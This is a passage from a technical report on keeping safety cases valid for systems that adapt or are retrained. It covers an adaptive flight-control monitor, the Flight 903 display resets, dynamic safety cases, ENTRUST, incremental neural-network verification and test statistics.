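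To see how they compare, suppose that a missed switch always destroys the aircraft and an unwanted one does so one time in ten. If the costs are in aircraft, c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 0.1. Let C, PB₁ and PB₂ each be 0.001, and let PA₁ be 1, because these are emergencies that the main system can't handle. The limit on expected losses then depends on how often flights need adaptive control:

| Flights that need adaptive control | Losses per million flights from missed switches | Losses per million flights from unwanted switches |
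|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 1 in 10 | 200 | 90 |
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 100 |

As emergencies become rarer, the monitor has fewer chances to miss one and more ordinary flights on which it can do harm. In the last row, the airline would be better off without adaptive control, because it would lose only the one aircraft per million flights that needed it, while the limit with adaptive control is about 100. For the limit to fall below one, PB₂ would have to be less than about 0.00001, a hundredth of its value in the example.

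This is pessimistic, because the formula treats an imperfect monitor as though it switched unnecessarily on every ordinary flight. If the monitor did so on only one ordinary flight in 1,000, the figure of 100 would fall to 0.1, and adaptive control would be worthwhile. Test flights could provide evidence for such a low rate, but a monitor may work well on thousands of smooth flights and react wrongly only in rough ones.

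### American Airlines Flight 903

This happened on Flight 903, the Airbus A300 whose pilots lost their instruments while recovering from an upset. The aircraft was levelling off at 16,000 feet when it slowed too much and stalled. It rolled steeply to both sides and fell more than 3,000 feet, and one passenger was seriously injured. The US National Transportation Safety Board, NTSB (1997), attributed the accident to the crew not maintaining airspeed and then not using the proper technique to recover from the stall.

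The safeguard made recovery from the stall harder, though it did not cause the stall. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), the computers that drew the cockpit displays applied the limit of 40 degrees per second. When the aircraft exceeded it, the computers reset themselves and ran a self-test. The main displays showed only a white diagonal line for 2 to 3 seconds, by the captain's estimate, and the first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest". The standby instruments were still available, according to the NTSB, whose account is more precise than Rushby's.

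The display computers correctly carried out a check based on the false assumption that an airliner never rolls that fast. Airbus told the NTSB that it knew of no earlier reset during an upset, so years of uneventful flights had not revealed the problem. The NTSB recommended changing the software to prevent such resets during an upset, and warning pilots about them in the meantime.

A monitor for adaptive control would have to handle the same kind of reading. A roll rate of 45 degrees per second could mean that the aircraft is out of control or that a sensor is broken. If the monitor acts on the reading, a broken sensor could activate adaptive control on a normal flight, but if it ignores the reading, it could miss a real emergency. Moving the threshold reduces one risk but increases the other. A second, independent sensor would help distinguish a loss of control from a sensor fault, but the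 safety case would then need evidence that both sensors keep working while an aircraft is tumbling.

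## How is a safety case updated or regenerated, and has a running system done it?

The accident on Flight 903 showed that an airliner can roll faster than 40 degrees per second. Anyone responsible for a safety case that assumed otherwise would have had to find every claim that relied on the assumption, decide which still held, and repair the rest. Engineers can do this by hand or have software compare the case with data from operation. They can also build a system that produces a new safety case from a template whenever the system changes. Researchers have built such a system for a simulated underwater vehicle, but apparently not yet for a real one.

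### Repairing a case by hand

Safety standards have long told operators to keep their safety cases up to date, with little advice on how to do it. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, drew on talks with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, who struggled to see which changes mattered and what else each change affected. Many safety cases also left their assumptions unwritten. Kelly and McDermid's answer is a form of change-impact analysis, which means working out which parts of a safety case a change could affect. It uses a case drawn in Goal Structuring Notation and has five steps:

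1. Recognise that something challenges the case, such as a new regulation, a design change or data from operation.
2. Find the claim, evidence or context in the diagram that it challenges.
3. Follow the links from there to everything that might lose support.
4. Decide how to repair the damage.
5. Rebuild the damaged part, from the highest damaged claim down to the evidence.

The repair may itself damage another part of the case, so engineers may have to go through the steps several times.

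Step 1 can be hard. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a buzzer that warns British train drivers of a signal at danger. The safety case assumes that drivers react to the buzzer, but if it sounds too often, they may learn to cancel it without thinking, which would make the assumption false even though nobody has changed the train.

Step 3 follows fixed rules. A challenge to a claim spreads up to the claims it supports, down to whatever supports it, and sideways to its context. A challenge to an assumption affects the claim it belongs to and everything under that claim. The rules are designed to flag too many effects, and an engineer then decides which are real. Kelly and McDermid recommend writing down the reason whenever the engineer decides a change has no effect, because a mistake in that decision can hide serious consequences.

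They demonstrate the procedure on a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor and must respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of its code gave a worst-case response time of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. Someone then discovers a flaw in the analysis tool. The flaw challenges the analysis results, and the challenge spreads to the claim of 2.7 seconds and then to the claim that the computer responds within 5 seconds.

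The tests still support the 5-second claim, with 2.6 seconds to spare, so the engineers could accept a weaker case or postpone the repair. They could also replace the damaged argument or rerun the analysis with a corrected tool, which Kelly and McDermid think is probably best. If the new result were 2.9 seconds, the engineers would update the old figure and refer to the new analysis, but the 5-second claim would not change. They would also have to keep the analysis's assumption that the times for individual computer instructions are correct.

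The repair is easy because the case has two independent kinds of evidence and a wide safety margin, which Kelly and McDermid compare to a car's crumple zone. Margins are especially useful for systems that change often, because the claim can stay the same when the evidence changes. Every new version that responds in 3 or 4 seconds supports the same claim that the system responds within 5 seconds.

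The method has limits because a diagram of the argument doesn't show every dependency. For example, engineers may calculate the probability of a hazard from a table of component failures. If the table changes, so does the calculation, but the diagram may not link the two. Kelly and McDermid also found software support vital for all but trivial cases, although an engineer still has to decide which effects are real. That is workable for a yearly upgrade but not for a robot that reconfigures itself every few minutes.

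Jaradat (2018), in *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases*, tried to reduce this work with safety contracts, which state what a component guarantees if certain conditions hold. Jaradat's contracts record thresholds for selected safety requirements so that engineers can compare them with operational data.

Suppose the delivery robot must stop within 1 metre and stopped within 0.7 metres in its trials. The contract would record 1 metre as the threshold. If worn brakes increase the distance to 0.8 metres, the claims that rely on the contract still have support. If the distance reaches 1.1 metres, those claims lose their support, and engineers can use the contract to see where to look. Jaradat described the finding that contracts could help with maintenance as preliminary.

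### Checking the case against operation

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed making such comparisons a permanent part of the safety case. Developers design a dynamic safety case to be reassessed and revised during operation, using monitored data or in response to a change. The paper set out principles, a lifecycle and an aviation example, and identified what a more formal method would need.

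The comparisons rely on safety performance indicators, which are measured quantities with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the safety case. A breach of the threshold casts doubt on that claim. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, also require an exposure, the period or number of events over which to count. "At most two failures" means little unless the reader knows whether it refers to ten attempts or ten thousand.

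The delivery robot could have one indicator for a claim about determinism and another for a claim about coverage:

| Part | Determinism | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | With the same software and saved settings, the robot gives the same steering command for the same image | The trials represent the conditions in which the robot delivers |
| Metric | Commands that differ when engineers replay recorded images | Deliveries with a pair of conditions missing from the trials, such as wet paving at night |
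| Threshold | 0 | 10 |
| Exposure | 10,000 images | 1,000 deliveries |

A single differing command would contradict the determinism claim, unless the engineers had not restored the settings properly. An eleventh delivery on wet paving at night would show that the robot is working outside the conditions its evidence covers more often than its developers expected, but not that it is unsafe.

The absence of a breach is weaker evidence than a breach. The next image could still produce a different command, and the coverage indicator counts only conditions that someone has listed and the robot can sense. Replaying images tests repeatability in only one configuration. To test a claim of invariance across versions, the developers could count how often any version takes more than 1.5 metres to stop.

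An indicator can show that a claim is in doubt without showing how much this matters. Denney and Pai therefore connect indicators to a risk model, which calculates how the causes of an accident and the safeguards against it combine. Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along the centreline of a runway, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. The accident is running off the side of the runway, and one safeguard disengages the neural network when its position estimates can't be trusted.

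In the example, this safeguard worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%. Denney and Pai set a limit of two failures in ten taxi operations. They then imagine that operators relax the safeguard to get more aircraft through the runway, allowing a larger deviation before the neural network disengages. The safeguard fails four times in the next ten operations. Adding the new results to the old ones gives:

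(24 + 6) ÷ (32 + 10) ≈ 71%

They also raise the estimated chance of obscured runway markings from 5% to about 6.7%. With both changes, the modelled probability of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to about 2.4 in 100,000. The new risk is 1.49 times the old but stays in the same official category. If operators also relaxed the emergency braking, the probability would rise to about 24 in 100,000 and exceed the approved limit.

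The aircraft might have had no accidents by then, so everyone could believe the changes were harmless. Denney and Pai call this practical drift, a gradual loss of safety through compromises that each look reasonable. They distinguish it from changes in the environment, such as markings that wear away.

The numbers are illustrative, but they show how easy it is to misread an indicator. A safeguard that still failed 25% of the time, as it did in the tests, would exceed two failures in ten operations about 47% of the time, so a breach would be weak evidence that anything had changed. The increase in risk also comes mostly from the obscured markings, which became a third more likely, while safeguard failures became only about a seventh more likely.

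The calculation also has a problem with exposure, because it counts six successes of the safeguard but only four operations with obscured markings. If obscured markings were the only reason to use the safeguard, it failed every time the aircraft needed it, and the new estimate should be 24 out of 36, or 67%. Developers have to count the occasions when a safeguard was needed, because an uneventful trip does not test it.

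Denney and Pai have built a preliminary version into AdvoCATE, a software tool for safety cases. It imports data from simulations or sensors, calculates the indicators and marks breaches in red. An earlier talk, *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), showed how the tool could also update the argument. Engineers attach a condition to a piece of evidence, for example that a signal has arrived in each of the last three time steps. The tool colours the evidence green, orange or red and passes the colour up to the claims.

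The talk gave two rules for deciding when a claim turns red. Under the strict rule, a claim turns red if any of its sub-claims is red. Under the permissive rule, it doesn't turn red if any of its sub-claims is green. The permissive rule seems wrong for a claim that needs all its sub-claims. For example, if the robot has to see the edge of the sidewalk and stop in time, it will fail with a broken camera even if its brakes work.

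The talk also gave rules for responding to changes in risk. If the estimated risk of an accident exceeds the limit, operators should stop using the system. If it rises but stays below the limit, they can improve the safeguards or accept the risk. If the risk of an accident rises although every known cause and safeguard is performing as expected, Denney and colleagues conclude that the design is incomplete. Such a rise is one of the few ways to detect a condition that nobody listed, though the evidence may come only after something has gone wrong.

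### ENTRUST: a case that completes itself

Regeneration produces a new safety case from a template instead of editing the old one. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for this called ENTRUST. The paper uses the term "assurance case" because the method also covers requirements other than safety.

Their main example is an unmanned underwater vehicle with three sensors that all measure the same property of the sea, such as salinity. A controller chooses the vehicle's speed and which sensors to switch on. The operators can't communicate with the vehicle during a mission, so it has to deal with sensor failures by itself. It has four requirements:

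- Take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements for every 10 metres travelled.
- Use at most 120 joules on the sensors for every 10 metres.
- Among the configurations that satisfy both limits, choose the one with the lowest cost, which depends on energy use and speed.
- If the controller finds no such configuration within 2 seconds of a change in a sensor's measurement rate, reduce the speed to zero.

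Before the mission, engineers can verify how the controller makes decisions, but they can't know how well each sensor will work at sea. So they complete the parts of the safety case about the controller and leave placeholders for the rest.

Engineers first describe the controller as four linked models, one each for monitoring, analysis, planning and execution. A model checker called UPPAAL then checks nine general properties of these models, for example that the controller never gets stuck and eventually carries out every plan it makes. It also checks the rule about zero speed. The vehicle's software runs the verified models directly, which avoids errors from translating them into ordinary code. Engineers also prepare a model of the sensors, with unknown values that the controller fills in during the mission.

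When a sensor's measurement rate changes enough to matter, the controller goes through these steps:

1. It enters the new rate into the sensor model.
2. A second model checker, PRISM, calculates the expected number of accurate measurements and the energy use for every configuration.
3. The controller discards configurations that break either limit and chooses the cheapest of the others.
4. It switches on any new sensors, switches off those it no longer needs and adjusts the speed.
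5. It puts the results from PRISM into the placeholders and stores the completed safety case.

There are seven ways to have at least one of three sensors switched on, and the controller considers 21 speeds from 1 to 5 metres per second. PRISM therefore checks 7 × 21 = 147 configurations.

At the start of the test, sensors 2 and 3 were on, each taking four measurements per second, and the vehicle travelled at 2.8 metres per second. It covered 10 metres in 3.6 seconds, enough time for about 29 measurements, some of them inaccurate. Sensor 3 then slowed to one measurement per second. This left about 18 measurements for every 10 metres, too few even if they were all accurate.

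The controller replaced sensor 3 with sensor 1, which takes five measurements per second but uses more energy for each. It also increased the speed to 3.2 metres per second. Sensors 1 and 2 could now take about 28 measurements per 10 metres, using about 77 joules plus the energy for switching. The regenerated case specified this configuration and included PRISM's results as evidence that it met the requirements.

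Calinescu and colleagues ran the vehicle's software in a simulator for 2,100 simulated seconds and introduced several such failures. They also calculated what would have happened if the vehicle had kept its original configuration:

| Failure | Sensors chosen | Speed chosen (metres per second) | Accurate measurements per 10 metres without adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 3 slows down | 1 and 2 | 3.2 | 13 |
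| Sensor 2 slows down | 1 and 3 | 3.1 | 15 |
| Sensors 2 and 3 both slow down | 1 | 2.1 | 7 |

After each failure, the affected sensors recovered. The controller detected this by briefly switching them on from time to time, and then returned to the original configuration. Keeping all three sensors on throughout would have provided enough measurements but exceeded the energy limit.

They also ran 30 experiments each for vehicles with three, four, five and six sensors, randomly varying the energy use and the cost formula. The controller found a suitable configuration whenever one existed and otherwise chose zero speed. They report no wrong decisions by the controller in any of these tests.

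Checking all 147 configurations took less than 1.5 seconds on a laptop, or under 10 milliseconds each. The checks before the mission typically took a few minutes per property and never more than 12. But the time needed during the mission grows exponentially with the size of the system. A fourth sensor would increase the number of configurations to 315, and checking them at 10 milliseconds each would take more than 3 seconds. The controller would then miss its 2-second limit and stop the vehicle, even if a suitable configuration existed. Calinescu and colleagues consider this version of ENTRUST suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. They suggest that reusing earlier results and checking likely configurations in advance could extend it to larger systems.

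A prototype currency-trading system also used ENTRUST. It relied on six online services, each with two possible suppliers. PRISM checked all 64 combinations of suppliers in less than 2 seconds after each change. The system had to complete at least 90% of its runs successfully, with a total response time of at most 5 seconds. If it found no suitable combination within 2 seconds, it skipped the trade.

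### What ENTRUST showed and what it assumed

ENTRUST shows that software can complete a new safety case after each reconfiguration, quickly enough for a system of modest size. The proof about choosing zero speed covers every configuration, so it supports a claim of invariance, but the claims about measurements and energy are true only of the current configuration and need new evidence after every change.

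UPPAAL checked only that the controller eventually plans for zero speed if the analysis takes more than 2 seconds, not that the vehicle stops by a deadline. At 5 metres per second, the vehicle travels 10 metres before the time limit expires, and then it still has to slow down. The template's main claim is that the requirements hold "at all times", but the vehicle takes too few measurements between a sensor failure and the reconfiguration.

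Calinescu and colleagues assume that the vehicle works correctly, obeys the controller and has the right requirements, and they leave these matters to a separate safety case. This division is reasonable, but it leaves a lot out of the regenerated case. For example, stopping may be dangerous in a shipping lane or a strong current. A controller required to stop there would meet its requirement, and the regenerated case would not show that the requirement was wrong.

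The method also depends on accurate models. The vehicle's controller responds to changes in the measurement rate. Suppose weeds cover a sensor, and it still takes five measurements per second but half of them are wrong. The sensor model would still contain the old accuracy, and the safety case would still include the claim that the vehicle takes at least 20 accurate measurements. That claim could be false even though the case has a correct structure and evidence from a reliable tool. To detect this, the designers would need another measurement, such as a regular comparison between two sensors.

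The evidence for the two model checkers consists of testing and their long record of use. The evidence for the template is Calinescu and colleagues' own judgment that the resulting cases were well structured and valid. They acknowledge that they had not tested ENTRUST in real-world conditions and did not yet have the industrial evidence needed to approach a regulator.

### Modules for cooperating robots

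ENTRUST rechecks all requirements after every change. In *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases*, Mirzaei, Cârlan and colleagues (2022) consider this too slow for groups of robots that can share their functions in thousands of combinations. They call these functions services and propose building the safety case from modules that match them. When the robots combine their services in a new way, software combines the modules in the same way.

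Each module lists its guarantees and its assumptions about the others. The software checks whether every assumption has a matching guarantee, without repeating the tests of each service. If a guarantee is missing or too weak, the robots must not use that combination.

Their example has two transport robots in a factory. To map obstacles, a robot needs a distance sensor, a program that detects obstacles and a program that draws the map. The function's failure rate is the sum of the failure rates of these three parts. If these are 2, 3 and 1 failures per million hours and the limit is 8, the total is 6 and the combination is acceptable. If the first robot instead borrows a distance sensor with a failure rate of 5 from the second, the total rises to 9 and the software rejects the combination.

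This is much faster than testing everything again, but it can miss problems that arise between modules. The borrowed sensor sits on another robot, so its data shows the factory from a different position and may arrive late over a wireless connection. The sum of the three failure rates includes neither problem. Someone would have to write a module about sharing data between robots and find evidence for it.

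Mirzaei and colleagues count 20 possible combinations in their example by choosing any three of six available services. This appears to be too many, because a complete map needs one service of each of the three types, and two services of each type give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. They are right, though, that larger systems can have too many combinations for engineers to write a safety case for each.

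They extended FASTEN, a tool for designing safety-critical systems, so that engineers can create the templates and link them to services. They then used it to write the case for the robots' initial configuration. They describe how software would rebuild the case during operation, but report no test in which it did. They left for future work the formal definition of the modules' guarantees and assumptions and the automatic check that these match.

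More recent work applies dynamic safety cases to collaborative robots, or cobots, which share a workspace with people. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) still found practical applications scarce. They produced templates for these cases and used cobot standards to work out what the cases should contain. They also identified safety performance indicators and examined how to monitor, assess and update claims about features such as force and speed limits.

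They propose adding a digital twin, a computer model that follows the state of the real robot, to reduce uncertainty and increase coverage. A twin could simulate situations that would be too dangerous to test with people nearby. Like the sensor model in ENTRUST, it would provide good evidence only where it matched the real robot. If the twin used the wrong friction value for a worn joint, for example, it could underestimate how hard the robot's arm might hit someone.

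Factories may also be reluctant to let a machine evaluate its own safety case. Adler and Feth, of the research institute Fraunhofer IESE and the sensor manufacturer SICK, describe machines that check whether too many of the assumptions in their cases are doubtful. They point out that this conflicts with traditional standards for industrial automation, where companies usually rely on dedicated protective devices such as light curtains. A light curtain stops a machine when someone reaches through a beam, whatever software the machine is running.

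### Was the earlier case wrong?

A more basic objection to all of these methods appears in the slides from the 2023 talk, which record the view that if an argument needs updating after the system goes into operation, it was invalid to begin with. On this view, frequent updates are a sign of poor safety cases.

The objection doesn't apply when the system or its surroundings have changed. The old case may still be correct for the old version, but the new version needs its own case.

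The objection is stronger when operation reveals an old mistake. The tool that analysed the reactor's shutdown computer was faulty before anyone approved the reactor, so the 2.7-second claim never had proper support. The reactor may have been safe, because the tests supported the 5-second claim. The engineers should still ask whether the reactor had been at risk all along, and whether other safety cases relied on the same tool.

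Some updates only supply evidence that the original case planned for. Before the underwater vehicle's mission, the engineers claim that the controller will check each configuration and choose zero speed if it finds none suitable. They don't claim to know which sensors will work, so adding the results later is consistent with the original claim. If they had claimed that one configuration would work for the whole mission, replacing it after a sensor failed would contradict that claim.

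Kelly and McDermid think a safety case will almost inevitably need updating, even if the system and the regulations stay the same, because the first version relies partly on predictions that operators can later compare with experience. Denney and colleagues want to use such comparisons to confirm that the risk stays within the approved limit, but they described their work as ongoing.

An update can also hide a loss of safety. When a claim loses support, Kelly and McDermid allow engineers to consider weakening the requirement. If the reactor's computer turned out to need 5.5 seconds, engineers could make the case consistent again by raising the limit from 5 seconds to 6, but they would also have to show that the reactor can safely wait the extra second.

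## What evidence is needed about the changed system?

To show that the reactor can safely wait the extra second, the engineers need evidence about the current system. Jaradat and Punnekkat write in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime* that evidence is valid only in the context in which engineers obtained it or to which it applies. A change to the system changes that context.

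Some evidence is more useful than the rest after a system changes. A proof may already cover the new configuration, and engineers can rerun old tests on it. A record of use without failures is the least useful, because it describes the system before the change.

### Proofs that hold for any weights

The proof about the oven's heater was short because the controller had learned only one number. Tiwari's *Formally Analyzing Adaptive Flight Control* analyses a design closer to a real product. The design comes from NASA research and uses a neural network to help a damaged aircraft follow the pilot's commands.

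The conventional part of this controller relies on a description of the undamaged aircraft. It compares the roll, pitch and yaw rates the aircraft should have with the actual ones, and reacts to the error and to the error added up over time. Damage has an effect that the description lacks. The neural network tries to cancel this effect and adjusts its weights throughout the flight. For a single axis, the error e behaves like this:

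rate of change of e = −5e − 10s + d

Here s is the error added up over time, and d is what remains of the damage's effect after the network's correction. Tiwari gives no numerical values for the gains, but 5 and 10 reproduce his results.

He needed a Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity that stability proofs rely on. He guessed its general form, V = e² + bs², and had a program search for a suitable b. It found b = 10, which makes the terms containing s cancel:

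rate of change of V = −10e² + 2ed

The right-hand side is negative whenever the error is more than a fifth the size of d, so V keeps falling until the error is smaller than that. If d never exceeds 10 degrees per second squared, for example, the error always comes back to about 2 degrees per second or less.

The weights affect this result only through d, so the result holds for every set of weights the network could learn. The safety case therefore does not need to be renewed when the weights change.

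The proof is less helpful on coverage. It covers any damage for which d stays small, but it doesn't show that d stays small. It would hold even for a network that always outputs zero, with d equal to the damage's whole effect. The developers still need evidence for the difficult part, which is that the network cancels damage well.

"Always comes back" also doesn't limit how long the return takes, and it allows larger errors in the meantime. In Tiwari's simulations, the adaptive controller followed commands far better than the conventional one, but the yaw rate oscillated rapidly. A proof that the error stays small doesn't rule out such oscillations.

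Proofs like this are hard to extend to larger systems. Tiwari reports in *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems* that even a model with five variables can be too much for automatic tools. One of his two solvers was fast but could not solve every problem, and the other was complete in theory but slow and unreliable. He also verified the design, not the software that implements it. But the method also produces a certificate, in this case the function V, which others can check independently. Engineers can also use it to build a monitor for the finished software.

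Rushby describes another approach, which argues that the conventional part of the controller keeps the aircraft stable if the adaptation is small, and that the adaptation stays small if the conventional part works well. Each claim depends on the other, so the argument is circular unless engineers can show that both hold at the start and that neither can fail first. Rushby suggests that a monitor could simply keep the adaptation small, and that designers might remove this restriction as a last resort.

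### Reusing a proof after retraining

The network in the flight controller computes a weighted sum of fixed functions. Networks that recognise images have several layers, and a proof about such a network usually applies to a single set of weights. If the developers retrain it, they normally have to start the proof again.

They can avoid this if the proof has margin. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, a 2021 paper, replaces each weight with an interval and proves the claim for every value inside it. Suppose a network outputs 2x₁ + x₂, both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the output must stay below 5. The highest output is 3. If each weight may rise by up to 0.9, the highest output is 4.8, so the claim holds for every retrained version within those intervals. If each may rise by up to 1.1, the highest output is 5.2 and the proof fails, although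 many versions within the wider intervals would stay below 5. When an update goes outside the intervals, the developers have to build new intervals.

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, calculate a similar margin for updates that change only the last layer. For a claim about a single output, it is roughly:

permitted change = distance from the limit ÷ largest signal entering the last layer

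The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the weights. If the proof shows that the output stays at least 6 away from its limit, and the signal entering the last layer never exceeds 3, the proof tolerates a change of up to 2.

For larger changes, a tool called IVAN reuses part of the old proof. A neuron that replaces negative sums with zero can be in one of two states, so even 50 such neurons have more than a quadrillion combinations of states. A verification program therefore starts with a rough calculation that allows for both states at once. If the result is too imprecise to settle the claim, the program picks a neuron, splits the problem into one case for each state, and tries again, building a tree of splits.

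IVAN saves the tree of cases from the old network's proof, removes splits that helped little, and starts the new network's proof from the remaining tree. It reuses only the division into cases and recalculates each case with the new weights, so a successful result is a complete proof about the new network, and the only harm from an unsuitable tree is lost time. In a small example, IVAN needed three calculations where a proof from scratch took nine.

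The table shows how many times faster IVAN was than starting again, by total time. A number below 1 means that it was slower.

| Network | Neurons | Weights rounded to 16 bits | Weights rounded to 8 bits | Weights changed randomly by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 300 | 9.5 | 3.1 | Not tested |
| Handwritten digits, simple | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 0.87 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 0.57 |
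| Small photographs, standard | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 0.69 |
| Small photographs, wide | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 0.96 |
| Small photographs, deep | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.05 |

Ugare and colleagues report average speed-ups of 2.4 times for the image networks and 3.8 times for collision avoidance. In the best case, a proof took 1.73 seconds instead of 75.54. But rounding the weights is a mild change. When the weights were randomly changed by 10%, IVAN was slower than starting from scratch on four of the five networks tested, because the old tree no longer suited the new network. The researchers argue that even a 2% random change to every weight alters a network more than rounding or fine-tuning usually does. That may be true of fine-tuning, but retraining a robot for rain could change its network more.

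The proofs also differ in how much they cover. Each proof about an image network shows that no small change to the pixels of a particular image can change the network's answer. It covers infinitely many images, but only ones close to an image the developers already had. A hundred such proofs about dry sidewalks provide no evidence about wet ones. The claims about collision avoidance cover whole ranges of inputs, which is possible because those inputs are a few numbers, such as distances and speeds, whereas nobody can describe "all images of a wet sidewalk" as a range of pixel values.

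Other methods reuse different parts of a proof. Cheng and Yan's 2020 method reuses earlier interval calculations, but Ugare and colleagues note that it handles only claims about the last linear layer of an updated network. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) applies IVAN's idea to successive questions about the same network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) stores combinations of neuron states that a verification program has found impossible, so that later searches can skip them. After retraining, engineers would have to check those combinations again, because the new weights may make them possible.

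### A better average can hide new mistakes

Developers cannot produce proofs for most large networks, so they rely mainly on tests. Rerunning old tests after a change is called regression testing, and developers can easily misread the results if they look only at the total.

Suppose version 1 of the delivery robot misreads 5% of 10,000 test images and version 2 misreads 4%. If both versions misread the same 3%, the results look like this:

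| | Version 2 correct | Version 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 correct | 9,400 | 100 |
| Version 1 wrong | 200 | 300 |

Version 2 is better on average, but it misreads 100 images, or 1%, that version 1 read correctly. The developers could not have learned this from the two averages alone, which are consistent with any number of newly misread images from 0 to 400. They therefore have to save each version's result for every image and compare them image by image.

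New mistakes can be more dangerous than old ones, because people may have taken precautions against the old ones. If version 1 had trouble with cobblestones, its operators probably kept it away from them, but they have no such precaution for something version 1 did well. New mistakes may also be concentrated in one kind of image. If 200 of the test images show brick edges and all 100 new mistakes are among them, version 2 misreads at least half of those images.

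This comparison requires repeatable results. If version 1 gives different answers for some images when the developers run it twice, some of the apparent new mistakes may be chance variation. The developers can measure this variation by first comparing two runs of version 1.

Ugare and colleagues mention two ways to deal with individual mistakes. The first is to fine-tune a network on the inputs it gets wrong while keeping its accuracy on the original training data. This fixes known mistakes, but accuracy is again an average and can hide new ones. The second is differential verification, introduced in 2020 with a tool called ReluDiff, which calculates how far the outputs of two networks can differ anywhere in a range of inputs. If version 1's steering command always stays at least 3 degrees inside its limit, and version 2's command never differs from it by more than 2 degrees, then version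 2 stays at least 1 degree inside the limit. Unlike a test, this covers every input in the range, but it depends on already having a proof about version 1.

Each extension of the operational domain needs its own tests. The developers also need test images that they have not used to choose between versions. If they keep retraining until every old image passes, success on those images no longer indicates how well the robot will perform on the street.

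### Counting demands without a failure

How many successful tests are enough? The answer depends on the failure probability the developers want to claim. Engineers call each occasion on which a system has to act correctly a demand. For the robot, a demand could be one street crossing. If it fails at a crossing with probability p, the chance that it completes n crossings without failing is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

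Suppose the developers want to claim that p is below 0.001. They need a run of successes so long that a robot with p = 0.001 would be unlikely to achieve it. If they accept a 5% chance of being misled, which corresponds to 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and they solve (1 − p)ⁿ = α for n:

n = ln α ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, this gives 2,995 crossings after rounding up, and for p = 0.0001, 29,956. A useful approximation is n ≈ 3 ÷ p, so a claim ten times stronger needs about ten times as many crossings.

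The 95% describes the test, not the probability that p is below 0.001. A robot with a failure probability of 0.001 or more would have at most a 5% chance of completing 2,995 crossings without failing.

An update interrupts the count. If the robot has made only 500 crossings since its last change, all successful, the developers can claim:

p < 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%

Before the update, 29,956 successful crossings could have supported an upper limit of 0.01% on the failure rate. The supported limit is now about 60 times higher, although nothing has gone wrong and the robot may well have improved.

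Frequent updates can make a claim impossible to support this way. A robot that makes 200 crossings a day needs 15 days to reach 2,995, so if the developers retrain it every week, no version reaches that total. Ten robots running the same version would need only two days. But if each robot learns from its own experience, they soon become different versions, and the developers can no longer combine their crossings.

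The same formula applies to regression tests. If version 2 had misread none of the 9,500 images that version 1 read correctly, the developers could claim with 95% confidence that it misreads fewer than about 0.03% of such images.

The calculation assumes that p stays the same throughout the count, which isn't true of a robot that learns as it goes. It also assumes that:

- the demands are independent, so the result of one crossing doesn't affect the chance of failure at the next;
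- the demands represent actual use, so each kind of crossing is as common in the tests as it will be in operation.

If the robot makes its crossings in groups of ten, each group on one street in one afternoon, all ten crossings in a group may succeed or fail for the same reason. In the worst case, 2,995 crossings count as only about 300 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 1%.

Unrepresentative tests can be just as misleading. Suppose the robot fails at 0.05% of daytime crossings and 1% of night-time crossings. If 1% of the test crossings are at night, the overall failure probability is about 0.06%. If 60% of crossings later take place at night, it rises to 0.62%, about ten times as high, even though the robot hasn't changed. An overall count of test results also doesn't show that the robot is safe in each kind of situation.

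*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends this kind of testing, most strongly for software at its strictest safety level. The standard also recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way, a problem Littlewood and Strigini examined in 1993 in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

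### When the old version's record counts

It seems wasteful to discard 29,956 successful crossings because of a small update. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out what such a record is worth if an assessor has reason to think that the new system is no worse. Their analysis requires that:

- the new system does the same job as the old one in the same environment;
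- the assessor can say how reliable the old system is, for example with 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands;
- the assessor can put a number c on their confidence that the new system's failure probability is no higher than the old one's;
- the new system has itself completed some number of independent, representative demands without failing.

Their method is a form of Bayesian inference, in which an assessor starts with beliefs about how likely each possible failure probability is, called the prior distribution, and updates them using test results. Few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution, so in conservative Bayesian inference the assessor makes only a few statements, such as those in the list. The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with those statements gives the worst result.

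Suppose an assessor knows that the old system fails once in 1,000 demands and is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The other 10% leaves open the possibility that the new system always fails. The worst-case expected failure probability is then:

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 10%

This is absurdly pessimistic, but a few successful demands rule out a system that always fails. The next table is for an assessor who is 99% sure that the old system's failure probability is at most 0.001 and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. For comparison, the last column is for an assessor who ignores the old system and initially considers every failure probability equally likely.

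| Demands without failure on the new system | Counting the old system's record | Also giving the old system a 50% chance of being perfect | Ignoring the old system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.47% | 8.3% |
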